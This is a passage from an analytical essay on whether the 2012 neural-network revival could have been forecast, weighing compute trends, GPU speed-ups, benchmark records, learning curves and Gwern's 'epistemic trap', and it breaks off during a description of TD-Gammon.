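His most useful claim for judging neural networks is about the years before 1990. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but the ones AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers took the gain as lower prices. In the 1970s they used machines that cost a million dollars, and by the mid-1980s they had the same power in workstations that cost tens of thousands. During the 1990s, the machines available for controlling robots went from 1 MIPS to 10, to 100 and finally to 1,000. Robots began to do things they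 couldn't do before, such as driving long distances at speed.

If Moravec is right, the slow progress of AI between 1960 and 1990 is weak evidence of what its methods could do on better machines, because people kept repeating experiments at nearly the same scale. The workstation speeds in the DARPA study fit his account, since a 1 MIPS computer that uses four instructions for each interconnect handles 250,000 interconnects a second. His point weakens the case against neural networks, but it equally weakens the case against symbolic AI and every other method of the period.

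### Objections to comparing computers with brains

The simplest objection is that nobody knows how much computing power it takes to match the brain. Moravec's 1988 figure and the DARPA study's differ by a factor of 1,000, or 15 years of progress at the usual rate. The DARPA panels assumed that every connection in the brain does useful work 100 times a second, while Moravec estimated how many instructions a well-written program needs to get the same result. Merkle, in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, discusses other approaches, such as counting the operations of synapses (the junctions between neurons) or allowing for the distance that signals have to travel. The question was still hard when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy took it up much later, and its investigator consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

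Moravec compared the output of a piece of nervous tissue with the output of a program, so he did not need to know what each neuron does. Some critics argue that his estimate must be too low because neurons are much more complicated than people used to think, but this objection misses his argument. He did have to assume that the rest of the brain resembles the retina. In his essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he admits that most of the brain remains mysterious and supposes that its other neurons do about as much computing as the visual ones.

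Moravec checked that assumption against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov used his brain, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power, a third of his brainpower would have sounded plausible too.

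Other critics accepted the numbers but questioned what they meant. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, a message to an online discussion group, took a figure of 10^14 bits per second for the brain from Moravec's 1988 book and compared it with a new Motorola chip that did 200 million 64-bit arithmetic operations a second. Fewer than 8,000 chips would match a brain by that measure, so Nagle concluded that the technology to build one already existed. Even if he was right about the hardware, nobody in 1990 could have programmed the chips to do what a brain does, so McCarthy had a point about missing ideas. Moravec answered that researchers would develop the programs on a computer as it grew, which makes fast hardware necessary for progress but not sufficient.

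In Moravec and Hanson (1998), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that. The DARPA study suggests one reason it would have failed: the massively parallel machines of the time were very hard to program, so a few researchers would have tested few ideas on them. It therefore makes sense to follow the price of a machine that ordinary research groups can buy and program, and to give less weight to supercomputer speed records.

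In the same exchange Moravec argued that intuitive intelligence needs trillions of operations a second and also trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. A figure in operations per second measures only how fast a machine must run once it has learned what to do. Acquiring that knowledge takes additional time, about 20 years for people. At the DARPA study's rate, a brain uses about 6 × 10^24 interconnects in that time, so a computer that only just matched its speed might also need 20 years to learn. The panels acknowledged that too little was known about how training time would grow in large networks.

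### Why graphics processors mattered

A graphics processor draws the pictures in a video game, which requires doing the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Training a neural network is similar work. Each layer multiplies a list of signals by a large table of weights and adds up the results, and most of these multiplications do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor does a few of them at a time, while a graphics processor does hundreds or thousands. The DARPA panels had understood that neural networks suited parallel machines, but in 1988 such machines were expensive and awkward, and the games market had not yet paid for the development of a cheap one.

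The clearest published evidence before the last cut-off date came from Stanford in 2009. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng explained that training was so slow that researchers had been shrinking their networks or leaving out examples. They used graphics processors to train deep belief networks, a type of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. This cut the training time for a network with four layers and 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day.

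Raina and colleagues reported speeds up to 70 times those of a dual-core processor in one version of their abstract and up to 55 times in another. The exact figure means little, because such speed-ups depend on the size of the network and how carefully the slower program was written. The speech network that set a record in 2009 gained less from graphics chips, a factor of 10 or 20. Even a factor of 20 equals more than six years of the usual trend, and 55 equals almost nine. The researchers got that improvement in the time it took to rewrite their programs.

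The effect on research was probably larger than these factors suggest. A researcher can try about a dozen ideas a year if each experiment takes a month, but hundreds if each takes a day. Networks were hard to train mainly because nobody could predict which settings would work, so being able to try many was especially valuable. Within two years, networks trained on graphics processors were winning public contests.

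Besides using graphics processors, researchers could get more computing power by spreading a network over many machines. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on ten million images, using 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores for three days. A single core would have needed about 130 years. Few universities could borrow that many machines, but almost any could buy a graphics card. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* describes the choice between the two approaches, each with its own engineering difficulties.

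In 1988, a reader of the DARPA study who simply trusted the long trend in computing prices would have done better than the panels did, even without knowing which technology would continue it. Nobody could have predicted at the time that it would be video game hardware. By the end of 2009, forecasters could have done better still, because the Stanford result was public and showed that the cost of a large network had just dropped by years' worth of ordinary progress.

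### Which method would benefit

The trend could show roughly when a network of a given size would become practical to train. For example, a network might use a billion interconnects to process one picture and be trained on a million pictures, going through the set 50 times. Passing the errors back takes about twice as much computation as computing the answer, so the total is 1.5 × 10^17 interconnects.

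| Year | Speed, if it doubles every 18 months from 10^7 in 1988 | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10^7 | 475 years |
| 1998 | 10^9 | Nearly 5 years |
| 2003 | 10^10 | 6 months |
| 2008 | 10^11 | 17 days |

A forecaster could have done this calculation in 1988 and got a date close to the revival, but would have had to choose the size of the network and the number of pictures. We used figures close to those of the 2012 ImageNet winner only because we know what that network looked like. If the network and the set of pictures were each ten times larger, the date would move to 2018. The calculation also assumes that a million labelled pictures exist, which a forecaster could not have inferred from the trend in chips.

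Forecasters could not tell from the trend which method would make the best use of the extra power. Deep Blue, the most famous success of fast hardware in the 1990s, won by searching through chess positions. Moravec based his own estimate on hand-coded vision programs. Faster machines also helped researchers train SVMs on more examples and run larger expert systems.

According to Moravec, the computers available to robotics researchers became about 1,000 times faster during the 1990s, yet by 1998 machine-learning researchers were leaving neural networks. A forecaster who had treated rising compute as a sign that neural networks would succeed would have been wrong for more than a decade. At the 1998 cut-off date, this history was slight evidence against the idea that networks needed only faster machines, although it did not rule out that they needed machines another 100 times faster.

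Graphics processors sped up some methods more than others, which was a small hint about which to favour. In the Stanford experiments, they sped up the deep belief network by a factor of 55 or 70, but sparse coding, a different way of learning features from unlabelled data, gained only a factor of 5 to 16 over earlier methods. The two results aren't exactly comparable, but a method that mostly multiplies large tables of numbers will clearly gain more from a chip built to do that. Faster calculation is useful only if it produces better answers, so a forecaster also had to compare how accurately the methods performed on the same task.

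## Reading the benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with known answers. Every method is tested on the same examples, so an observer can compare neural networks with rival methods without trusting either side. The scores are public and dated, so the observer can also work out how much warning each one gave. The warning times below run to October 2012, when the ImageNet result came out and most vision researchers changed their minds.

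### Handwritten digits in 2003

MNIST is a set of pictures of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In August 2003 Simard and colleagues reported the best score on it so far and listed it with earlier results, including these:

| Program | Distortions added to the training digits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, 1990s | Affine | 1.6% |
| Ordinary SVM | Affine | 1.4% |
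| LeCun's convolutional network, 1990s | Affine | 0.8% |
| Best SVM | Affine | 0.6% |
| Two-layer network, 2003 | Affine | 1.1% |
| Two-layer network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.7% |
| Simple convolutional network, 2003 | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simple convolutional network, 2003 | Elastic | 0.4% |

Distortions turn one training picture into many. Affine distortions shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole digit. Simard and colleagues added elastic distortions, which imitate an unsteady hand by moving each pixel a small random amount while keeping neighbouring pixels moving together.

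The record error rate was 0.4%, against 0.6% for the best SVM, or 40 mistakes against 60 on 10,000 digits. If two equally good programs made unrelated mistakes, chance would produce a gap of 20 or more about one time in twenty. Luck in training can produce a similar gap. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained five networks of the same design on the same digits, starting from different random weights. The best made 29 mistakes and the worst made 50.

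The comparison was also uneven, because the table includes no SVM trained with elastic distortions. The convolutional network only tied with the SVM when both used affine distortions, and it led only when trained with elastic ones. A sceptic could fairly have said that Simard and colleagues had found a better way to make training data, which any method might use.

The improvement in networks since the 1990s was a more interesting sign. With affine distortions, error fell from 0.8% to 0.6% for convolutional networks and from 1.6% to 1.1% for two-layer networks. Simard and colleagues had hardware about 30 times faster, which let them go through the training set hundreds of times, but they also changed how they measured error during training, so faster hardware may not explain all of the improvement.

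The record persuaded few people, for understandable reasons. Neural networks were unfashionable enough to hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, and this paper appeared at a conference on document analysis. Critics such as Bienenstock and Geman had accepted years earlier that networks could read digits but doubted that they could do much else. There was also little room for improvement. People misread about 0.2% of these digits, so a program as accurate as a person would have misread only about 40 fewer images than the best SVM. Simard and colleagues themselves thought MNIST was too small for most methods to learn from properly.

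They also made the bolder prediction that convolutional networks would do best on visual tasks in general, because an ordinary network ignores the layout of a picture. An ordinary network would do just as well if it were retrained on digits whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way, whereas a convolutional network uses information about which pixels are neighbours. The prediction was right, but a test on digits could not confirm it. Although the MNIST record gave 110 months of warning, it justified only a small change in forecasters' views.

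Later MNIST records removed few mistakes. In 2010 a plain network with many layers reached an error rate of 0.35%, five fewer mistakes than in 2003. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* takes this result as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. By February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues had reached 0.23%, 17 fewer mistakes than in 2003, by averaging the answers of 35 networks.

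### Speech from 2009 to 2011

The standard speech recogniser in 2009 had two parts. A hidden Markov model represented how sounds follow one another, and a mixture of bell curves scored how well each possible sound fitted a short slice of the recording. In December 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton replaced the mixture with a deep network in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*. They tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences that speech researchers had used for years. The network got 23.0% of the sounds wrong, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

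The lead was small, and the test covered only 24 speakers. Mohamed and colleagues also reported the lowest test error among many versions of their network. Of the versions in their tables, the one that did best on a separate group of practice speakers had a test error of 23.5%. Reporting that result instead would have cut the lead from 1.4 points to about 0.9. But the exact design hardly mattered, because their networks with four or more layers generally had test errors between 23% and 24%.

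Anyone who knew the history of this benchmark had reason to be careful. A recurrent network from 1994 had scored 26.1%, and at least three other methods had since overtaken it. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that another group improved the old approach by a similar amount at about the same time, using techniques from larger recognisers rather than a deep network. One such system reached 21.7%, better than several deep networks and about one point behind the best. The paper also warns that gains on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to harder tasks with large vocabularies.

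In this case they did carry over. In August 2011 Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reported results on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations. Their deep network cut the share of words wrong from 27.4% to 18.5%, or by about a third. Similar networks had already cut errors by 16% on spoken searches. By late 2012 Hinton and colleagues could list results on five tasks:

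| Task | Hours of training speech | Error, old method | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0%, with far more data | 12.3% |

The networks won every time, but by very different amounts. On broadcast news they removed only 7% of the errors. A forecaster at the end of 2011 would have had to rely mostly on the Bing and Switchboard results, because this table came out almost a year later.

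The Switchboard experiments also show how easily someone could have tested networks and rejected them. A network with one hidden layer, roughly the kind people had tried in the 1990s, got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the old method. A researcher who repeated only that experiment on a new computer would have concluded that the sceptics were right. Giving the network a longer stretch of sound to work with cut the error to 25.7%. Arranging about the same number of weights in seven hidden layers cut it to 19.6%, and further adjustments brought it to 18.5%.

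Supporters of the old method could still reply, with good reason, that it matched the network when it had more data. With 2,000 hours of speech and several combined passes over each recording, it reached an error rate of 18.6%, about the same as the network achieved with 309 hours. That gave the network a large advantage when data was scarce, but it didn't show which method would win when both had plenty. The Google result suggested that the network would, since it won there with thousands of hours of speech, while its rival had even more.

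Hinton's students had carried the method to the companies, so these were not fully independent discoveries. But Microsoft, Google and IBM were comparing networks with their own best recognisers, which they had spent years tuning and had a strong incentive to keep. For vision, the TIMIT result gave 34 months of warning and the Switchboard result gave 14. For speech itself, TIMIT came 20 months before Switchboard, enough time for a careful reader to ask whether anyone was trying the method on a bigger task.

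### The image contests of 2011 and 2012

Dan Cireşan, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, wrote a fast program for training convolutional networks on graphics processors. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011*, calls the resulting network DanNet and says that it won all four contests it entered before ImageNet 2012:

| Contest | Date | Months before October 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese handwriting | May 2011 | 17 |
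| Traffic signs | August 2011 | 14 |
| Dividing images into regions | March or May 2012 | 5 to 7 |
| Finding dividing cells in cancer tissue | September 2012 | 1 |

Schmidhuber is a party to the dispute over credit and wrote this list to show that DanNet came first. He also gives two different dates for the image segmentation contest. But contest organisers withhold the answers and score every entry, so their records are a good check on his claims.

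The traffic-sign contest passes that check. INI, the German institute that ran it, lists DanNet at 99.46% correct, people at 98.84%, a network from LeCun's group at 98.31%, and random forests, the best other method in the contest, at 96.14%. Random forests made about seven times as many mistakes as DanNet, a difference of over 400 signs in a test of more than 12,000 pictures. Chance could not explain a gap that big, and convolutional networks from two separate laboratories had beaten every other method.

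Traffic signs are a fairly easy test. People design them to be flat, bright and easy to tell apart. The benchmark had only 43 kinds, and each picture came with the position of the sign marked. A critic could still have doubted that networks could recognise a chair from any angle.

CIFAR-10 was a better test of that doubt. It contains tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, such as birds and planes, in varied poses and against varied backgrounds. In 2011 an earlier network from Cireşan's group got 19.5% of them wrong, slightly worse than the best published error rate, 18.5%. So at the last cut-off date, networks had the best results on signs and handwriting but were slightly behind on ordinary photographs.

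That changed within weeks. In February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues reported an error of 11.2% on CIFAR-10, which they reached by averaging the answers of eight networks. Individually, the networks had an average error of 17.4%, and five of them would have broken the old record. The same report gives an error of 6.5% on Chinese characters, against 10.0% for the previous best method. That task has 3,755 characters, so the result is good evidence that networks could handle thousands of categories. Cireşan's team scored these results itself, whereas the contest organisers had scored the earlier wins. But the data were public, so the report gave eight months of warning that anyone could check.

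### ImageNet

In the main ImageNet contest, a program makes five guesses about each photograph and is wrong if none of them matches the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (2014)*, the organisers' account, gives these winning errors:

| Year | Entrants | Winner | Winner's error | Runner-up's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | Hand-designed features and an SVM | 28.2% | 33.6% |
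| 2011 | 4 | Hand-designed features and SVMs | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | 6 | AlexNet, a deep convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% |

Hinton's group entered a network usually called AlexNet. A second version, which also used extra training pictures, reduced the error rate to 15.3%.

The SVMs' wins in 2010 and 2011 were much weaker evidence against neural networks than they looked, because large deep networks did not enter until 2012. The closest entry in 2010 was probably an MIT program called Hminmax, which came fifth with an error of 54.4% and was apparently related to Poggio's layered models of vision. A forecaster could have learned from the list of entrants that large deep networks had not competed, but one who read only the winning scores might have thought that SVMs had beaten networks twice.

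The methods were also more alike than their names suggest. LeCun pointed out in 2013 that the usual system of 2006 to 2012 detected edges, combined them, pooled the results over neighbouring areas and passed them to an SVM, which is close to what a convolutional network does. The main difference was that people designed the first stage by hand, while a network learned every stage from the labels. An observer who understood this in 2011 could have guessed that networks would at least be competitive on ImageNet, because most of their structure already worked in existing systems.

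*Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research project AI Impacts, examines whether AlexNet broke with the earlier trend. It compares the improvement in 2012 with the improvement the year before, and finds that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years' progress. The size of the jump depends on how one measures progress. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm of the error, or one divided by the error, to the error itself, because going from 50% error to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%.

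| Measure | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years of progress made in 2012 | Jump, after taking off the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | About 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | About 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | About 6 years |

The arithmetic is right, but a line through two points can't show how much the scores usually vary. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". If the 2011 winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, the last row would give a jump of about 14 years. Only four teams entered that year, and if the winning team from Xerox had not entered, the best score would have been 31.0%, worse than in 2010, and there would have been no progress to extrapolate.

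The other entries in 2012 make the trend look even weaker. The best of them, at 26.2%, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, and Xerox itself slipped to 27.1%. Across the three years, the best score without a deep network improved by an average of one point a year. At that rate, an improvement as large as AlexNet's 9.8-point lead would have taken nearly ten years. So AI Impacts' result is a reason not to call AlexNet a miracle, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it from earlier ImageNet scores. By any of the three measures, a forecaster who extended the trend at the end of 2011 would have expected an error of about 23% or 24% the next year.

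AlexNet's margin of victory was too large to dispute. On a test of 100,000 photographs, its 9.8-point lead meant that it got about 9,800 more right than the runner-up. A large improvement was also possible because the 2011 winner was still about 20 points less accurate than a trained person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that a person who had studied the categories made only 5.1% errors, while five untrained people got a median of 81% right.

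Other people could repeat the result, which mattered at least as much. In 2013, 16 of the 18 teams in the main contest beat the winning score of 2011, and most entrants used deep convolutional networks. Andrew Howard, who entered alone as a consultant, got an error of 13.6%, lower than AlexNet's the year before. His entry was good evidence that training networks no longer took the special skill that researchers had for years believed it did. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision (2026)*, the winning error then fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest.

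Even then, networks did not win everything. In 2013 ImageNet added a harder task, detection, in which a program must find every object in a picture and draw a box around it. A team from Amsterdam won with a score of 22.6. Their system relied mainly on hand-designed descriptions of colour and used a network only to adjust the final scores. A team from Toronto, where AlexNet was developed, scored 11.5, and one from Illinois that built on AlexNet scored 1.0. A forecaster who looked only at detection would have thought networks were overrated. A year later nearly all the teams were using networks, and the best detection score had almost doubled.

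### How to judge a benchmark record

Researchers often set records, and most do not lead to a revolution. These results suggest a few checks, all possible at the time, that would have helped forecasters pick out the important ones.

Converting the percentages into numbers of examples makes the results easier to judge. The network's lead on MNIST was 20 digits, about as much as luck in training could produce, while its lead on ImageNet was thousands of photographs. A much better method can only score much higher if the best existing score is far from perfect. The competing methods should also have had the same training data, which they did not on MNIST.

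A win on one task may only mean that somebody spent years tuning a program for it, but wins on tasks with little in common are harder to explain that way. LeCun's 2013 talk lists ten tasks, with dates, on which convolutional networks were best. Five of the dates are 2011 or earlier, and those tasks range from tracing cells in brain images to recognising human actions in films. LeCun had little reason to list tasks on which networks lost. He also dates the cancer-cell result to 2011, while Schmidhuber puts the contest in September 2012, so the five may really be four. Even so, four or five unrelated tasks are much broader evidence than the digits and cheques of 1998.

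Who gets the result also matters. A method's inventors know all its tricks and want it to succeed, so success by someone else is better evidence that it will spread. The best early example is the Microsoft paper of 2003, because John Platt, who co-wrote it, was an expert on SVMs. The contests of 2011 were weaker evidence of this kind, since both leading teams on traffic signs came from laboratories that had defended networks for decades.

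| Result | Months of warning | Was the lead clearly more than luck? | Had the wins spread? | Did outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, August 2003 | 110 | No | No | Yes |
| TIMIT, December 2009 | 34 | Doubtful | No | No |
| Traffic signs, August 2011 | 14 | Yes | Yes, from handwriting | No |
| Switchboard, August 2011 | 14 | Yes | Yes, from TIMIT and voice search | Partly |
| CIFAR-10 and others, February 2012 | 8 | Yes | Yes, to photographs | No |
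| ImageNet, October 2012 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Within a year |

The results that gave the longest warning of the revival were weak. August 2011 was probably the first month in which the scores alone should have changed a sceptic's mind substantially, because networks won by wide margins on telephone speech and on traffic signs within weeks of each other. Sceptics could easily have missed these results, because speech researchers announced one at their own conference and the other came from a contest at a neural network conference, which few sceptics had much reason to attend.

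## Reading small experiments: how far ahead, or how fast improving

A benchmark score shows how well a method works with the data and computers its users have today. To estimate how well it would work with ten times as much of either, a forecaster needs a learning curve, which plots a method's error against the amount of training data, the size of the network or the compute. The height of the curve at today's resources is the method's current error, and the slope is how fast extra resources reduce it. A method with a much higher error today can still be more promising than its rival if its error keeps falling after the rival's has stopped.

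### Two curves that cross

Suppose two methods learn to sort pictures, and *x* is the number of training examples in thousands. In this invented case, their error rates are:

- established method: 0.05 + 0.25*x*^(−0.5)
- neural network: 0.60*x*^(−0.3)

| Training examples | Established method | Network | Network's error ÷ established method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0% | 60.0% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 12.9% | 30.1% | 2.3 |
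| 100,000 | 7.5% | 15.1% | 2.0 |
| 1 million | 5.8% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| 3 million | 5.5% | 5.4% | 1.0 |
| 10 million | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.7 |

The established method's error rate can never fall below 5%, perhaps because the people who designed its features left something out. The network's error rate has no such limit and halves with every tenfold increase in examples. The network therefore overtakes the established method near 3 million examples, although up to 100,000 it makes about twice as many mistakes and does not seem to be catching up.

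Rates of improvement can mislead too. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the established method cuts its error by 57% and the network by 50%, so the established method is both ahead and improving faster. Its slowdown appears only at the next tenfold increase, when it cuts its error by 42% and the network again by 50%. A forecaster who assumed that these last two rates would continue would expect the curves to cross at about 5 billion examples. They would cross sooner than that, because the established method keeps slowing as it nears its floor.

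The network's error rate might also have a floor. Initial error rates of 60.0%, 28.5% and 15.1% would fit a curve that levels off at 5%, in which case the network would never overtake the established method. Only the middle figure differs from the table, by about 1.5 points, and chance often makes that much difference on a test of 1,000 pictures. A good slope over a narrow range is therefore a reason to run a bigger experiment, but not to be confident about its result.

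### The learning curves that existed

Researchers at Bell Labs had this problem in mind in the early 1990s. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, sketched three classifiers whose order changes: the one with the lowest error after 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for anyone who has more than 15,000. They could not afford to train every candidate on a full database, so they looked for a way to predict the final error from smaller runs. They assumed that

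test error = *a* + *b* / *l*^α

training error = *a* − *b* / *l*^α

where *l* is the number of training examples, *a* is the floor, and *b* and α determine how far the errors are from it. As *l* grows, the test error falls towards *a* and the training error rises towards it, so the average of the two is always *a*. If the established method in the invented example followed these equations, it would have a test error of 7.5% and a training error of 2.5% at 100,000 examples. The average would reveal its 5% floor long before it got there. But a network big enough to memorise its training set has a training error of zero whatever its floor is, so the method does not work for it.

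Cortes and colleagues tried their method on LeNet, the laboratory's digit-reading network, and an enlarged version of it. They predicted from three smaller runs that the enlarged network would have less than half the original's error after training on all 60,000 digits. This convinced them that the full run was worth three weeks of computing, and its result agreed well with their prediction. They also found that error fell more slowly on harder tasks. If that is true in general, small experiments are most likely to make a method look less promising than it is on hard problems, such as recognising ordinary photographs.

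They compared networks only with other networks. But two of them, Cortes and Vapnik, published the SVM in 1995. The laboratory then had both methods, plenty of labelled digits and a tested way to extrapolate learning curves, so its researchers could have plotted both methods on one graph. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues used a supercomputer to measure the curves of small networks, but they were testing a theory about how fast networks learn and did not need a rival method for that.

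The most striking learning curves from before the revival came from Microsoft. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) asked whether to improve a grammar checker by working on the program or by giving it more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on this task, and trained four learning methods on increasing amounts of it. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. In one set of results, the error rate on "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% with a million words to 1.2% with a billion.

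*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, cites this experiment as a case where "the curves cross" and the neural method eventually wins. This overstates the result, because the only neural network among the four methods was a single-layer perceptron, and the experiment could not show how a network with many layers would do. A reader in 2001 might even have concluded that the choice of method was becoming less important, since two of the programs were increasingly making the same mistakes. When one of them made a mistake, the other was right 26% of the time with a million words, but only 16% of the time with a billion.

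Banko and Brill proposed that researchers spend less effort comparing methods on small training sets and more on building large ones. Simard and colleagues, also at Microsoft, cited the experiment in 2003 when they argued that a system's quality depends mainly on its training set. So at least some neural network researchers knew about these curves by the 2003 cut-off date, and they took the curves as a reason to collect more data, which would help SVMs too.

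### Whether a forecaster could have drawn the decisive graph

The most useful graph would have compared a deep network with an SVM using hand-designed features, on the same photographs, as their number grew from thousands to a million. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, Gwern writes that he is usually good at accepting what trends on a graph imply, but cannot remember any performance graphs for connectionism. He asks "what graph should I have believed", and if there was none, why not. None of the curves from Bell Labs or Microsoft is the graph he wanted. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) use two crossing curves to show why a single score can't summarise a method. They also warn that some methods get worse with more data, so even the right graph would not have been a perfect guide.

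Nobody could have drawn this graph in 1998 or 2003. Fei-Fei Li's well-known collection before ImageNet had about 9,000 pictures. In the invented example, a graph that stopped at that size would end with the network making more than twice as many mistakes as its rival. Researchers had enough labelled digits, but both methods already read them so well that their error curves would have run close together near zero. Sceptics also did not think digits were a fair test.

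By 2010 the ImageNet contest had supplied more than a million labelled photographs, and graphics processors had made large networks practical. Someone could have trained both methods on 10,000 photographs and then on 100,000, using about a tenth of the computing needed for a million. The comparison would have given at most two years' warning, and only to someone who could already build a good deep network and was willing to publish two rounds of probably poor results, even though they had more to gain from entering the contest.

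In speech recognition, by contrast, deep networks outperformed other methods even with little training speech, so a lack of data had not been the obstacle. The Switchboard experiments showed that the more useful curve was error against the number of layers, and researchers had previously lacked the compute to train many layers. A forecaster who watched only the supply of labelled data would have expected networks to take over speech recognition later than they did.

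### Layer-by-layer training in 2006

In 2006 researchers found a way to train networks with more layers. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI systems, lists two papers from Toronto that July and one from Montreal in December. The method starts with unlabelled examples. The first hidden layer learns regularities in the raw input, for instance by learning signals from which the input can be reconstructed. The program passes those signals to a second layer, which learns regularities in them, and so on. It then adds an output layer and trains the whole network with backpropagation on labelled examples. People call the layer-by-layer stage "pretraining".

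Pretraining's inventors thought that backpropagation usually failed in deep networks because it started from random weights, which led it to poor solutions. They thought pretraining gave it a much better starting point. They were partly right, since pretraining helped, especially when labels were scarce, and the speech network that set a record in 2009 used it. But the plain network that did so well on digits in 2010 started from random weights, as did the networks that won the traffic-sign contest and ImageNet. With more labelled examples, faster computers and random weights of a suitable size, researchers did not need pretraining for these tasks.

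An attentive forecaster could have doubted the explanation in 2006. LeCun's convolutional networks had been learning several layers without pretraining since the late 1980s, so random starting weights did not always ruin a deep network. But the experimental result did not depend on the explanation. Researchers had trained deeper networks and found that the extra layers helped, which weakened the old argument that deep networks were impossible to train.

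A forecaster who also accepted the explanation would have watched for the wrong things, such as larger collections of unlabelled pictures and better ways to pretrain. They might have paid too little attention to ImageNet, whose value was in its labels. They would have been waiting for projects like Google's 2012 network, which trained on ten million unlabelled images, but the network that changed the field that year trained on labelled photographs. Unlabelled data became very important well after the revival, when language models began to learn from huge amounts of ordinary text.

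The 2006 papers should therefore have made a revival seem moderately more likely. They described small experiments by people who already believed in neural networks, and didn't show how far the improvement would go. But they also gave other researchers a reason to try deep networks again, and more attempts meant more chances of success, whether or not that reason was sound.

### Gwern's trap

Gwern argues that neural networks' poor early results and the lack of a graph that would have vindicated them have the same cause. When computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers can improve a program by building in what they know about the problem. The methods that benefit most from this tend to gain least from extra compute, but nobody can yet run the larger experiments that would show it. A general method such as a neural network therefore looks worst just when people are deciding what to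 fund.

Poor results then help to deny a method the funding it needs to improve. Making networks work takes many failed attempts, because people can't work out the right techniques in advance. Before computers became cheap, each serious attempt needed a supercomputer, and nobody would pay for hundreds of failures without a successful prototype, which couldn't be built without those failures. Gwern calls this an "epistemic trap". Researchers escaped it only when a single graphics processor was enough to try out ideas and set records, and by then so much cheap compute had accumulated that progress looked sudden.

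Gwern concludes that there is "no alternate history where connectionism somehow wins the day in the 1970s". He thinks it would have made little difference if someone had invented backpropagation in the 1950s or convolution in the 1970s. He accepts that researchers with the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on supercomputers years earlier, but he denies that they could have found those techniques without cheap computers.

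Minsky's experience supports part of this. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu (2024) quotes Minsky recalling his hope that a big enough network "might get lucky" and learn to imagine things. Liu reports that Minsky gave up because he could not afford a few million neurons.

The argument is hard for a forecaster to use, because it would excuse any method that keeps failing. Gwern was writing in about 2019, when he already knew which approach deserved the excuse. But the trap hides how well a method performs more than it hides how fast the method improves as it is scaled up. Even a researcher with little money can train three small networks of different sizes and see whether the largest does best. One researcher did this in the early 1990s and got notable results.

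### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon by letting it play against itself. The game depends heavily on judgement, because looking far ahead is impractical. There are 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, so the number of positions grows several hundredfold with each turn, compared with 30 to 40 times in chess.

For each position, the network estimates White's chance of winning, and each player makes the move with the best estimate for its side. After each move, the program compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the weights so that the previous estimate would have been closer to the new one. At the end of the game it uses the actual result. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the rule as

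change in weights = α × (*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ) × Σ λ^(*t*−*k*) × ∇*P*ₖ

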